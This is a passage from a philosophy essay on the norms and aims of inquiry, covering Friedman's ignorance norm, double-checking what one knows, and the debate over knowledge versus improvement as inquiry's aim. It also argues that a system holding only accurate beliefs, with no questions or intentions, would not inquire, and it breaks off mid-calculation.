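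The norm about belief is stricter, because people believe many things that they don't know. Both norms forbid inquiring into a question while believing or knowing its answer, but neither settles whether to give up the inquiry or the attitude. Both allow some further inquiry. Someone who believes that one person in a café is drinking tea may still ask who else is. Someone who has made up her mind may collect more evidence to convince a stubborn friend. She may even reopen the question a minute later, as long as she drops her belief first. Believing an answer also doesn't require being certain of it.

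### The evidence for the norms

"It is raining, but I wonder whether it is raining" sounds terrible because the speaker expresses a belief and then reports an attitude that, under the norms, she ought not to combine with it. Reports about other people can sound wrong too. Suppose some colleagues are planning a surprise party for John, and one of them says that John thinks everyone is going home after work but is wondering where everyone is going after work. The others would be confused about John's state of mind.

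Friedman also draws on cases where a mistake would be very costly. A doctor about to operate should check the details again, and many people feel that she shouldn't yet believe that she has them right. Friedman's rule explains this feeling. Let I stand for inquiring into the details, B for believing an answer about them, and O for "ought":

1. O(not both I and B). This is Friedman's rule.
2. O(I), because the stakes are high.
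3. Therefore O(not B).

The step to the conclusion relies on a principle about "ought" that Friedman assumes without argument, though it is a plausible one.

A weaker norm would forbid inquiring only when a person is *aware* that she knows the answer. Friedman replies that if inquiring into what one knows weren't wrong, becoming aware that one knows couldn't make it wrong. But awareness can make that difference. If your glasses are on your head, it is sensible to search the house for them until you notice where they are, because then you no longer have any reason to keep looking.

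### Wondering about what one has forgotten

Archer (2018), in *Wondering about What You Know*, uses Friedman's example of the lost keys to argue against her. The woman hasn't written down where her keys are, and nobody is around to ask. Wondering where they are is a good way to jog her memory, and it may be the only way. If a friend had seen where she put them, she could save time with an ordinary inquiry by asking the friend. The ignorance norm forbids both wondering and asking, though both seem reasonable.

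Friedman could say that the woman breaks the norm but does nothing objectionable. Archer answers that the norm would then be more like "a friendly suggestion". A better reply is that the fault lies in her forgetting. Ideally she would just remember where the keys are, but she can't do that at will, so wondering is a sensible way to jog her memory. This fits Friedman's cautious wording, on which the combination is at least "sub-optimal" and inquiring may still be appropriate in other respects. But on this reading the norm describes an ideal state of mind and isn't useful as advice to someone who has forgotten something.

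Archer also points out that it is natural to say "I'm wondering whether the bank is open. I believe so, but I'm not sure." If wondering involves suspending judgment, as Friedman holds, this speaker both believes the bank is open and suspends judgment about whether it is. She should therefore be in conflict with herself, but she doesn't sound conflicted. Friedman's best answer is that "I believe" often works as a hedge, so the speaker may only mean the bank is probably open.

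### Checking what one knows

It is harder for Friedman to explain why people check things they *know*, because "I know" is not a hedge. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard (2022) first sets aside checking for show. Eliza is certain that she bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to reassure an anxious friend, so she isn't inquiring. Gwenyth is inquiring, because she looks up her confirmation to make sure she bought the tickets. Friedman and Woodard agree that a person can know something now and check it later, but they disagree about whether she can reasonably keep her knowledge while she checks. Woodard thinks she can, and gives four examples.

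| Who checks, and how | What they already know | What checking can add |
|---|---|---|
| Deming tries the handle of her front door | The door is locked | Certainty, and knowledge that she knows |
| Riley, in an algebra exam, puts the solution back into the equation | x = 15 | Greater confidence |
| Sam looks in his backpack two days before a trip | He packed his bottle of hot sauce | A belief that new evidence is less likely to upset |
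| Carla examines blood platelets with an electron microscope after others have used light microscopes | Platelets contain "dense bodies" | More justification, and protection against the errors of a single method |

If knowledge already required everything in the last column, hardly anyone would know anything. So people who already know still have something to gain, and these people all seem to be acting well.

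Friedman would say that people should drop their beliefs while they check them. Woodard objects with the example of two students who both know the answers to many questions in a maths exam. Alysha prepared thoroughly and has time to check her work, but Brad doesn't have time to check his. If Alysha gives up each belief as she checks it, her greater care temporarily leaves her not knowing answers that Brad knows, which seems backwards.

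A defender of the norm could instead say that the checkers are asking some other question. Perhaps Deming wants to find out whether she *knows* that the door is locked. But it is hard to find another question for Riley, who just wants to be more confident that x = 15. In *The Ignorance Norm & Paradoxical Assertions*, Woodard adds that the substitute question may have a known answer too. Suppose a laboratory has sequenced a virus's genome and asks another to confirm the result. The scientists may really be asking whether they got the sequence right, but they can deduce that they did if they know what the sequence is and what they reported.

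### Why the assertions sound odd

If people may inquire into what they know, Woodard has to explain why "It is raining, but I wonder whether it is raining" sounds bad. One of her explanations is that a speaker who asserts something proposes that everyone in the conversation treat it as settled, while a speaker who wonders about it aloud treats it as unsettled. It isn't odd for one person to say that it is raining and another to wonder whether it is, but a speaker who does both undermines her own proposal. This would explain why the sentence sounds bad even if there is nothing wrong with wondering about what one knows.

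This explains only part of the evidence. The colleague who reports on John doesn't raise doubt about where everyone is going, so his report doesn't undermine itself, but it still sounds wrong. Woodard says that people disagree about similar reports, such as "She's wondering whether the stove is off, though she knows that it is." The guilty Morse is another problem for the explanation, because it is hard to imagine him wondering, even silently, who the killer is.

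Woodard's other, more convincing explanation is that some inquiries may not involve wondering, curiosity or any other interrogative attitude. In that case the ignorance norm could be true of wondering even though people may inquire into what they know. It is fine to say "I know I bought the tickets, but I'm checking again, to be sure", or "Although I know the boat is seaworthy, I'd better check, just to be certain", where "although" makes it unlikely that the speaker has changed her mind halfway through. We can also verify, confirm or double-check *that* something is so, whereas we can only wonder *whether* it is. If she had to choose between the two, Woodard would choose this explanation. It accounts for Morse and John as well as for Riley, but it gives up Friedman's view that every inquirer has a question open in thought.

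### Keeping the norm

Woodard reports a reply from Jeremy Fantl and McGrath that remarks about checking what one knows sound acceptable only if we imagine the speaker wavering. They may be partly right. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* discusses Guido Melchior's claim that when people check whether something is so, they tend to think they don't know it. But they could be mistaken, so this tendency doesn't show that checking destroys knowledge.

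Another option is to explain how someone can keep her knowledge and still have a reason to inquire. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, holds that people who double-check are making sure that they have knowledge, and that it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, holds that we can reason from what we know, but argues that an inquirer may have good reason to set some of it aside. An accountant adding up a column of figures a second time, for example, would defeat the purpose by relying on her first total, even if she knows it is correct. This seems to describe double-checking well, but it gives up the strict ignorance norm, since the accountant is inquiring into something she knows.

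*Suboptimal Knowledge* keeps the ignorance norm and accepts that people sometimes ought to inquire into what they know. Tom learned at school that the capital of Finland is Helsinki. An evil genius will destroy the planet unless Tom names the capital correctly, and Tom has time to look it up. He knows the answer and clearly ought to check it. This is consistent with the norm, which forbids only the combination of knowing and inquiring. But if Tom ought to inquire, and ought not to inquire while knowing, then something is defective about his *knowing* that the capital is Helsinki. It is hard to see what could be wrong with that knowledge, even if it isn't enough to rely on when the planet is at stake.

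Some philosophers would say that Tom no longer knows the answer once so much depends on it. Woodard discusses Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's chart. Friedman's argument about high stakes implies that such a surgeon shouldn't believe it is the left kidney, so Brown and Friedman disagree about nearly the same case. Brown's description is more natural, because it doesn't require the surgeon to forget or doubt anything before she looks at the chart.

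### Knowing that there is an answer

The puzzle in Plato's *Meno* is that nobody can inquire into what she knows, because she has no need to, or into what she doesn't know, because she won't know what to look for. Willard-Kyle (2023) takes both worries seriously in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, accepting the ignorance norm but arguing that people can also know too little to inquire properly. On this view, one should inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true, complete and direct answer. For instance, a detective shouldn't ask who committed a murder if she lacks the evidence to know that there was one.

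Suppose someone asks which of three people, Moe, Larry and Curly, came to a party. Each either came or didn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete answers, including that none of them came. "There was no party" isn't among the eight, because it isn't a direct answer. Under Willard-Kyle's norm, one shouldn't ask the question without knowing that there was a party.

The norm goes against the common assumption that epistemology can criticise answers but not questions. It is supported partly by a parallel with assertion. Many philosophers think we should assert only what we know, and a question's having a true answer is like an assertion's being true. The norm would also explain another odd sentence, "I don't know that Russell quit smoking, but why did he quit?" The norm doesn't cover conditional questions, so someone who isn't sure may still ask "If Russell quit smoking, why did he?"

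Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, objects that the norm is too strict for people who make mistakes. In Falbo's example, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. Russell never quit, and in a 1959 BBC interview he claimed to stop smoking only to eat and sleep. Gertrude can't know that her question has a true answer, because it doesn't have one, so under Willard-Kyle's norm she shouldn't have asked it.

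Falbo thinks whether Gertrude may inquire depends on her evidence. She proposes that one may inquire into a question only if it isn't rational to be sure that inquiring won't improve one's epistemic position on it. If Gertrude has overwhelming evidence that Russell went on smoking, she probably shouldn't inquire into the question. But if she has strong, misleading evidence that he quit, her inquiry satisfies Falbo's condition. It may also help her, because looking for his reasons is a likely way to discover her mistake.

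Willard-Kyle could reply that Gertrude breaks the norm but has a good excuse, just as people do when they assert something false on good evidence. That would explain why we don't blame her, but it doesn't fully answer Falbo, who thinks Gertrude's inquiry is a good way to correct her error and not just a forgivable lapse. Willard-Kyle's norm identifies what is wrong with the question of why Russell quit, but it doesn't follow that Gertrude was wrong to pursue it, given her evidence.

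In a later paper, Willard-Kyle argues that one can be ignorant with respect to a question only if it has a true answer, just as one can be ignorant of a proposition only if it is true. On this view, Gertrude isn't ignorant of why Russell quit, because that question has no true answer. So if proper inquiry requires ignorance, it also requires a question with a true answer. But the ignorance norm, as Friedman states it, forbids only inquiring into a question while *knowing* the answer, and Gertrude doesn't know any answer. Someone could therefore accept Friedman's norm and still side with Falbo.

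### Accurate beliefs and high credences

Together, these norms would rule out every question for someone who knew every truth. The ignorance norm would rule out questions with a true answer, and Willard-Kyle's norm would rule out the rest. On Woodard's view, such a person might still check some of what she knew, unless she were also completely certain of it all and knew that she knew it.

Accurate beliefs need not be complete, however. Before Friedman's window counter starts counting, she has no belief about how many windows the Chrysler Building has, and so no false one. A system could have only true beliefs and still lack answers to most questions, and the ignorance norm would allow it to inquire into those questions.

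High credences leave even more room for inquiry. Friedman imagines four fair coins that someone has tossed out of sight. A person who knows the odds has a credence of 1/16 that all four landed heads and 0.9375 that they didn't. If she has a bet on the result, she can reasonably wonder about it and go to look. With ten coins, her credence that they didn't all land heads would be about 0.999, and it would still be reasonable to look. The question stays open despite her high credence, as it did for the woman who kept her lottery ticket.

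A simple calculation shows what she could gain by looking. One common measure of a credence's inaccuracy is its squared distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If her credence p matches the chances, its expected inaccuracy is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For the four coins, this is 0.9375 × 0.0625, or about 0.059. If she can see the coins clearly, looking reduces it to 0. At a credence of 1, the expected inaccuracy is already 0, so by this measure looking gains her nothing. Friedman thinks it can be reasonable to look even then. If a machine could toss a fair coin infinitely many times, the chance of getting only heads would be 0, but one might still want to see whether it had happened.

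Woodard mentions results by David Blackwell and I. J. Good, who proved that gathering *free* information never makes one's decisions worse in expectation. Checking nearly always takes some time or effort, though, so it makes sense to check a surgeon's notes but not every high credence one has.

A fallible system would have plenty to check. Suppose its credences are well calibrated, so that 99 percent of the statements it gives a credence of 0.99 are true. Out of 10,000 such statements, about 100 will be false, and the credences alone won't show which ones. The system might also get evidence that its reasoning is unreliable, such as a bug in a program it used. Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that anyone who gets such evidence ought to double-check.

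Most of the norms discussed here restrict inquiry without requiring it. *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* (Whitcomb and Millson 2023) distinguishes "norms of restriction", which make it irrational to wonder about certain questions, from "norms of expansion", which make it irrational *not* to wonder about others. The ignorance norm, Friedman's rule about belief, Willard-Kyle's norm and Falbo's alternative all limit which questions one may pursue, so a system that never inquired would comply with all of them.

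## Whether inquiry must have an aim

Philosophers who disagree about curiosity, suspended judgment and the ignorance norm mostly agree that inquiry is goal-directed. If they are right, it seems a system without goals could never inquire, however accurate its beliefs. But they disagree about what the goal is, and Friedman has come to doubt that inquiry needs the kind of goal they have in mind.

### Knowledge and checkmate

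Kelp (2021), in *Inquiry, Knowledge, and Understanding*, compares inquiry to chess. Checkmate is a *constitutive* aim of chess, which means that an activity without that aim isn't chess. Two children who push the pieces around to make patterns aren't playing chess, because neither is trying to checkmate the other. Kelp argues that knowledge is the constitutive aim of inquiry into specific questions, such as whether your father owns a certain record, while inquiry into general phenomena, such as inflation, aims at understanding. Buckareff (2023), in *The Constitutive Aim of Inquiry*, takes understanding to be the aim of inquiry as such.

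*Two for the Knowledge Goal of Inquiry* (Kelp 2014) uses stories about detectives to argue that inquiry aims at more than a true belief, even one supported by good evidence. In the first story, a private detective has a one-month contract to find out whether anyone in a man's office murdered the man's wife. On the first day, a colleague with a strong motive confesses and signs a statement. The detective concludes that someone in the office did it and flies to the Caribbean for the rest of the month. The confession was false, but the real killer happens to work in the same office. The detective has excellent evidence for his true belief, but he doesn't know that someone in the office did it, because he is right by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who made such examples famous in 1963.

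Kelp then argues as follows.

1. Someone who has accomplished a project is released from every commitment to accomplish it. A runner who signed a contract to run a marathon owes nothing more after 42.195 kilometres.
2. If the goal of inquiry were true belief, justified belief or both together, the detective would have accomplished his inquiry on the first day.
3. But his contract still binds him. He has a good excuse for sitting on the beach, but his client could call him back to work without negotiating a new contract.
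4. So the goal must be something he hasn't reached, and knowledge fits.

The other argument is about progress. Two more detectives hear a false confession and conclude, correctly, that a murderer works for a certain company. One goes on holiday. The other discovers that the man who confessed has a watertight alibi, so she no longer knows what to think. Kelp finds it plausible that she has made progress, since she can rule out a suspect. The two detectives were equally far from the goal when they heard the confession, and the one on holiday has made no progress since. If she is now closer than he is and still hasn't reached the goal, he can't have reached it either, although his belief is true and justified.

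The argument from the contract may depend too much on the details of the case. The client paid the detective to *find out* something, and finding something out requires knowing it. So this client was owed knowledge, but other inquirers may want less. The argument from progress avoids this problem, though a defender of true belief could insist that the detective with no belief has moved away from the goal and merely has better evidence than before. This reply is a little strained, and Kelp's description of her seems more natural. But both arguments compare knowledge only with states that fall short of it, so they don't show that inquirers never want more than knowledge.

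### Better than before

Falbo argues in *Inquiring Minds Want to Improve* (2023) that inquiry aims at epistemic improvement, which may fall short of knowing the answer or go beyond it. Her main example is a version of Brown's surgeon, Evelyn, who already knows which kidney to remove but looks at the file one last time. Falbo, as quoted by Haziza, says Evelyn's inquiry would be "superfluous" if inquirers aimed at knowledge, because she already has it. Defenders of the knowledge aim would have to say that Evelyn either doesn't know or isn't really inquiring, and Falbo finds both implausible.

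Some inquirers don't expect to reach knowledge. Suppose a woman planning a garden party wants to know whether it will rain in nine days, though she is aware that nobody can know this yet. She compares some forecasts, looks up the rainfall for the month, and goes from having no idea to being about 80 percent confident that it will stay dry. Her inquiry seems to have gone well. Kelp could reply with H. H. Price's remark, quoted in *Inquiry, Questions, and Actions* (Guilielmo 2024), that belief is "a second best" when we can't get the knowledge we wanted. She would certainly prefer to know, but she set out to get a good estimate and she got one.

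Haziza replies that pursuing an aim one has already achieved can be rational, and supports this with everyday cases. Ann asks her roommate Beth to wake her at seven. At seven Beth knocks on the door, unaware that Ann woke up two minutes earlier. Carlos buys tomatoes for shakshuka on his way home because he can't remember whether he has any, but he already has plenty. Beth and Carlos are both behaving sensibly.

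On this account, Evelyn is making sure that she knows. In Haziza's sense, people make sure of something when they want it to be so, aren't yet sure that it is, want to be sure *because* they want it to be so, and act to satisfy both wants. A driver who presses the lock button three times wants the car to be locked, though it may have locked the first time. Evelyn likewise wants to be sure that she knows which kidney it is because she wants to know, and she wouldn't reopen the file if she didn't care about knowing.

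This shows that one can check what one knows and still be aiming at knowledge. But Beth and Carlos don't realize that they have already succeeded, whereas Evelyn might know that she knows and check anyway, because a mistake would be so terrible. Haziza allows for this by letting "sure" stand for any stronger state that Evelyn lacks, such as absolute certainty that she knows. But then Evelyn gains an improvement beyond knowledge by checking, as Falbo said, and the remaining disagreement is about whether she wants that improvement for the sake of the knowledge. Haziza claims only to show that double-checking is no reason to prefer Falbo's view, not to refute it.

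Falbo's view also has trouble with the detectives. It easily explains why the one who uncovers the alibi has made progress, since she has got rid of some misleading evidence. But the detective with the contract greatly improved his position on the first day. If any improvement achieved the aim of inquiry, he would be free to stay on the beach. So Falbo needs to say how much improvement is enough, and presumably this depends on what the inquirer needs the answer for. A surgeon needs more than someone planning a party. That sounds right, but it means that inquirers can't know when they have finished just from knowing that they aim at improvement, unlike chess players, who know the game ends at checkmate.

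In *Inquiry Beyond Knowledge*, Beddor argues that if knowledge doesn't require absolute certainty, it can't be the aim of inquiry, and proposes that inquiry aims to maximise the epistemic value of our credences. Suppose a credence is more valuable the smaller its expected squared distance from the truth. If the woman planning the party started with a credence of 0.5 in rain, that distance was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At a credence of 0.2 it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so her credence has improved even though she doesn't know whether it will rain. This aim also allows her to keep inquiring until she is certain.

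All these proposals describe the aim of inquiry as a state of mind, but none of these states is enough to make an activity inquiry, so we also need to know what inquirers do. Carr's biologist could come to know for certain how many beetles will be in her ecosystem tomorrow by burning it tonight. Kelp gives the example of someone who goes to a brainwashing service to have a belief implanted, and agrees that this person isn't inquiring.

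### Inquiry without a finish line

Philosophers call an activity telic if it has an end that completes it. Walking home is telic because someone who gives up halfway hasn't walked home. Strolling isn't telic, since someone who cuts a stroll short has still strolled. By this test, finding out who stole a bicycle is telic but investigating who stole it isn't, since a detective may investigate a case for ten years and retire without having found anything out.

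Friedman (2024), in *The aim of inquiry?*, argues that inquiry isn't essentially telic. She questions the common assumption that gaining some mental state, such as knowledge, is an essential goal of inquiry. She also discusses verbs such as "notice" and "win", which seem to pick out only the last moment of a process. Guilielmo puts "find out" in the same group and concludes that inquiring can't be the same as finding out, since finding out is one way an inquiry may end.

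The grammar of these verbs doesn't show whether inquiry must have an aim. Someone who stops looking for her keys before finding them has still looked for them, so looking isn't telic by the test above, but she was plainly trying to find them. The test shows only that someone can inquire without reaching an answer, which nobody denies. To show that someone can inquire without aiming at one, we would need an example.

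Two friends who have argued about free will every week for thirty years might be inquiring without aiming to settle the question. They read new books and think up new objections, but they would both be sorry if someone settled it. Adolf Reinach, an early twentieth-century philosopher whom Guilielmo discusses, would have to count their inquiry as a failure, because he held that a deliberation that ends in "I don't know" has failed in its own purpose. Nicholas Rescher described inquiry as "ultimately incompletable", which seems to fit the friends better.

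Kelp could answer that people who play chess for company still try to win. When one of the friends raises an objection, she offers it as a reason to think that some answer is wrong, so she may well be aiming at the truth that evening. Deigan says much the same about the man who wonders about the word "power" to pass the time. This is a good reply, and it means the example isn't decisive. But the two friends do show that inquirers needn't want to finish their inquiry.

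Friedman's own proposal is that asking questions is central to inquiry. She uses "asking" broadly, to cover more than putting a question to someone out loud. A man who wonders whether it is raining can ask his wife, ask himself what the forecast was, or in effect ask the world by holding a hand out of the window. Each time, he arranges to receive information that bears on his question. In a phrase that Guilielmo quotes, when we ask questions we "try to remake our informational environments" to fit what we are asking. We may be hoping for knowledge, certainty or just a better guess.

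On this proposal, we can say what inquiring is without choosing between Kelp and Falbo. It also handles the cases that caused trouble for accounts based on aims. The client of the brainwashing service acquires a belief without putting a question to any source of information. The biologist who burns her ecosystem doesn't ask how many beetles there will be tomorrow, because she decides the number.

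Not all asking is inquiring, though. Drucker's speaker at the rally, who shouted a rhetorical question, wasn't looking into anything. Friedman can account for this, because she takes inquirers to be acting on attitudes such as curiosity when they ask. She also treats inquiry as an activity here, whereas in her work on suspended judgment a person could count as inquiring into a question just by having it on their agenda.

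Inquiry still involves goals under this proposal. Friedman writes that "every inquirer is acting with some aim", and that inquiring isn't a reflex or a tic. Someone who asks a question on purpose has at least the goal of asking it, and usually hopes for an answer. So even if inquiry isn't essentially telic, it doesn't follow that something with no goals could inquire.

### Attitudes and actions

Like Haziza, Guilielmo argues that an inquirer needs both a questioning attitude and actions that the attitude guides. He also requires an epistemic goal, which could be knowledge, understanding or something weaker, so his account is neutral between Kelp and Falbo. Merely wondering how decaffeinated coffee is made isn't enough for inquiry. Answering a question isn't enough either, since a quiz contestant who blurts out a guess with no idea what the capital of Honduras is hasn't inquired.

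The quiz example is an objection to *Simply Finding Answers* (Smith 2020), which defines inquiry as the activity whose aim is to answer a question and leaves the inquirer's attitudes out of the definition. Smith could reply that the contestant is trying to *give* an answer, not to *find* one. That seems right, but it is hard to explain what trying to find an answer is without mentioning something in the person that keeps her working on the question.

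For Guilielmo, once a questioning attitude has started an inquiry, its main role is to keep the inquirer on the question. Questioning attitudes guide inquiries much as intentions guide actions. When a child plays hide-and-seek with his little brother, the question of where his brother is leads him to picture possible hiding places, check the kitchen, rule it out, and try the next room. If he stops asking himself the question, the search is over, even if he keeps walking around the house. The actions in an inquiry can also be purely mental, such as searching one's memory or testing whether an argument is sound.

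Kelp accepts a much less demanding view, which he calls "lightweight". On this view, even beliefs that we form automatically through perception can result from inquiry, because forming them is a way of finding things out. Falbo and Guilielmo both object that this clashes with the ordinary idea of inquiry as something people do intentionally. It also fits badly with the comparison to chess, since players don't deliver checkmate automatically. If Kelp's view were correct, a system that only forms beliefs could already be inquiring when it takes in information and comes to believe it, even if it has no question in mind and does nothing to answer one.

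Falbo describes a case that seems to show that the attitude is unnecessary. Before a bungee jump, an operator checks that the harness is secure, and then he and a colleague each check everything again as a matter of routine. They may know that it is secure and not be curious about it. Guilielmo replies that they are following a code of conduct, not inquiring, and compares them to someone who knows that Jack Ruby shot Lee Harvey Oswald and explains his reasons to a doubtful friend. The comparison is a poor one, because the colleague would stop the jump if he found a frayed strap. He is using the check to see whether the harness is safe, while the man explaining about Ruby isn't trying to find anything out.

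It would be better to say the operator has a question in mind but isn't curious about it. The account in Daniel Friedman (2024), who is not the Friedman discussed so far, would allow this. It says inquirers must intend to answer a question and act on that intention. The operator has such an intention, and so does Masny's weary detective, who looks for the stolen bicycle because it is his job. So inquiry seems to require both an attitude and an action, although the attitude can be an intention rather than curiosity. Anyone with such an intention clearly has a goal.

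### Three ways of being goal-directed

Friedman points out that people who call inquiry goal-directed may have its structure in mind, or its norms, or the mental lives of inquirers. For the question of whether something without goals could inquire, three claims in particular need to be kept apart:

- An answer would satisfy an attitude such as curiosity.
- The activity of inquiring has an end.
- The inquirer is an agent with goals for the world.

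The following cases separate them.

| Case | Would an answer satisfy the attitude? | Does the activity have an end? | Does the person have a goal for the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train passenger sees a lit window in a farmhouse at three in the morning and is curious who is awake | Yes | No, because she does nothing to find out | No |
| A birdwatcher counts the herons on a lake out of curiosity | Yes | Yes, she is trying to get the number | No, she would be as happy with four as with nine |
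| A conservationist counts them to decide whether to fence off the shore | Yes | Yes | Yes, she wants the herons to thrive |

The passenger's curiosity would be satisfied if she learned who is awake. That doesn't mean she wants anything to happen in the farmhouse, or that she will act on her curiosity. The train goes on and she forgets the window. Even the birdwatcher, who is actively inquiring, has no preference about how many herons there are. The conservationist does have a preference, and she would keep it even if she lost all interest in counting.

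If curiosity is a desire to know, as Haziza holds, then the passenger does have a goal for the world in a minimal sense, because she wants to come to know something and her own mind is part of the world. But her desire is only about what she knows, and it doesn't favour one answer over another. Researchers who hope to build AI without goals, such as those at LawZero, the non-profit behind Scientist AI, have more reason to worry about goals like the conservationist's than about hers.

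The birdwatcher is a harder case. She has no preference about how many herons there are, but she wants to count them, so she may cut back some reeds or chase away a dog that disturbs the birds. Someone who cares only about getting an answer can still have reasons to change the world to get it, and Carr's biologist would have a reason to burn down what she was studying. The passenger has no such plans, because curiosity alone doesn't commit her to doing anything.

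## Whether a system with only accurate beliefs could inquire

A "system with only accurate beliefs" could be one that has no false beliefs but does have curiosity, intentions and plans. Nothing stops such a system from inquiring. The phrase could also describe a *bare believer*, which has accurate beliefs or credences and no desires, intentions or questions. There is a simple argument that a bare believer can't inquire:

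1. Inquiring into a question requires having that question open.
2. Having a question open requires an interrogative attitude toward it, such as curiosity or wondering.
3. Accurate beliefs and credences, however many there are, don't amount to an interrogative attitude.
4. So a system doesn't inquire just by having accurate beliefs, and a bare believer doesn't inquire at all.

Friedman doesn't set out the argument in this form, but her work supports each premise. In *Inquiry and Belief*, she imagines an actor who prepares for a role by following a detective around and copying her actions, such as driving to the suspect's house and knocking on the door. The detective is inquiring, but the actor, who doesn't care who robbed the bank, isn't. Inquiry doesn't require bodily movement, since Descartes inquired into what he could be certain of just by thinking. Friedman concludes that an inquirer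 must be trying to figure something out. In *Zetetic Epistemology*, she holds that a question is on someone's research agenda exactly when they have an interrogative attitude toward it, which makes the second premise close to a definition.

The covered coin and lottery ticket examples support the third premise, because two people had the same credence but only one had a question open. The same can be true of one person at different times. She might drop a question without answering it but keep her credences in the possible answers. Friedman describes such a person as "at rest" with respect to the question.

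In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) adds a case like Friedman's Big Bang example. A teacher asks Maria, a young student, which of the eight planets is the largest, but Maria hasn't yet learned what any of them are. She is uncertain about the answer without having any credence that it is Jupiter, because she has no concept of Jupiter. Teague could again point to a partial answer, such as "one of the eight", but Maria could think that without being uncertain, for instance if the teacher had told her the answer.

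### Who would reject which premise

Earlier sections discussed most opponents of these premises. *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension* also opposes them. It starts from the idea that the function of our cognitive processes is to generate knowledge, treats beliefs, credences and suspensions of judgment as moves in inquiry, and derives the norms for all three from that function.

| Opponent | Premise rejected | Reason | Would a bare believer inquire? |
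|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp's "lightweight" view | 1 | Forming a belief automatically, through perception, can already be a way of finding things out | Yes, when it forms beliefs in this way |
| *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension* | 1, on a natural reading | Forming a belief is itself a move in inquiry | Perhaps, if its function is to generate knowledge |
| Smith | 2 | Inquiry is an activity that aims to answer a question, whatever the inquirer's attitudes | No, unless something can have that aim without an intention |
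| Daniel Friedman (2024) | 2 | An intention to answer the question is enough | No |
| Someone who combines Raleigh on suspended judgment with Jane Friedman on inquiry | 3 | Suspending judgment is a kind of believing, and whoever suspends judgment is inquiring | Yes, if it has the right beliefs about its evidence |

If Daniel Friedman is right, the second premise is false, but we can easily repair it by replacing "an interrogative attitude" with "an interrogative attitude or an intention to answer the question". The conclusion still follows, because having only accurate beliefs doesn't give a system that intention either.

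The combination in the last row would be a more serious challenge. But it strangely implies that a system with accurate beliefs about its own evidence would be inquiring into every question it knew it couldn't settle, including how many grapes each person alive has eaten. Masny avoids this by also requiring an intention to reach a judgment, but a system with only beliefs has no such intention.

The most direct way to count a bare believer as an inquirer is to reject the first premise. But it isn't obvious that an artificial system has the function that *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension* attributes to our cognitive processes. The chapter also distinguishes beliefs, which can amount to knowledge and so aim at it directly, from credences, which serve it only indirectly. A system that formed only credences would therefore contribute to knowledge without forming any attitude that could itself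 be knowledge.

Pautz (2015), in *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, objects to a version of Friedman's account on which someone can inquire while doing nothing. This objection doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that an interrogative attitude be necessary for inquiry. If Pautz is right, inquiry also requires doing something, and a bare believer lacks both the attitude and the activity.

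### Learning by accident and by design

A bare believer can learn a great deal by accident, as people do when they smell coffee, but it never acts in order to find something out. Friedman points out that people aren't "mere informational filter-feeders". A bare believer would be one, taking in whatever evidence came its way, though it might be extremely good at drawing the right conclusions from it.

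Herschel, the astronomer who proposed the terms "passive" and "active" observation, compared the passive observer to someone who sits still and listens to a story told in pieces at long intervals. Often she realises only afterwards that she should have paid more attention to a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. The active observer is more like a lawyer cross-examining a witness. She can compare one part of the testimony with another and ask about any discrepancy while the witness is still there.

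Herschel also wrote that passive and active observation "differ rather in degree than in kind". Even so, a bare believer needn't be inquiring to some small degree, because inquiry depends on having a question rather than on observing actively. An astronomer with a question about the sun's atmosphere can't arrange an eclipse, so she waits for one and watches. Her observation is passive, but she is clearly inquiring. A toddler who knocks over a jug learns something about glass by acting, though he may not have had a question about anything. Having a question needn't be a matter of degree, even though people can pursue one more or less actively.

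### The true belief machine

Paulson (2023), in *Epistemic Normativity & Epistemic Autonomy*, imagines a human being who learns everything passively. A chip in her brain receives updates from a supercomputer and gives her true beliefs about a wide range of subjects. She no longer reflects, draws inferences or inquires, but she still moves and acts, and other people can't tell that anything has changed. Paulson calls this the "true belief machine", after Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users pleasant experiences in place of a real life.

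Paulson argues against the view that the epistemically right thing to do is whatever leads to the best ratio of true to false beliefs. On this view, everyone should get the chip if it improves that ratio. Paulson thinks a person would be better off epistemically if she had reached the same beliefs by reflecting, inferring and inquiring. The third premise depends only on whether the chip's users inquire, and even someone who would gladly accept the chip can agree that they don't. This is part of how Paulson describes them, so the example doesn't prove the premise. But the description seems coherent, since a person could have more true beliefs than the most dedicated researcher without ever looking into anything.

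One objection is that the user has no beliefs, because a belief must be able to play a part in inferences and she no longer makes any. Paulson replies that she might still be disposed to draw inferences but never need to, just as someone who would fetch herself water may never have to if others always bring it. And even if her states aren't beliefs, they still represent the world accurately and guide what she does, and we can call them "belief\*s". This reply works for the present argument too, since replacing beliefs with belief\*s doesn't give the user any questions.

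Paulson also considers a user who very much wants to know whether chocolate is toxic to cats. An ordinary person would look it up, but this user can do nothing if the machine doesn't send her the answer. She isn't a bare believer, because she wants to know something. On Friedman's view, she has a question open but has lost the ability to pursue it.

The machine could also respond to its user's interests, much as a phone shows its owner the traffic before she leaves home. Suppose her curiosity about chocolate causes the machine to send the answer. It is then much less clear that she isn't inquiring, because her curiosity gets her an answer just as typing a question into a search engine would. We have a clear case of someone who never inquires only if each answer arrives before she gets curious, or if she is never curious about anything.

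### Two theories and a test

A numerical example shows what a bare believer can work out and what it would still have no reason to do. Suppose exactly one of two theories, A and B, is true, and a system has a credence of 0.5 in each. There is a test that gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. The probability of a positive result is therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55,

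and that of a negative result is 0.45. By Bayes's theorem, the system's credence in A should change as follows:

- After a positive result: 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82
- After a negative result: 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

We can again measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between a credence and the truth. The expected inaccuracy of the system's credence in A is now 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it runs the test, the expected inaccuracy afterwards is

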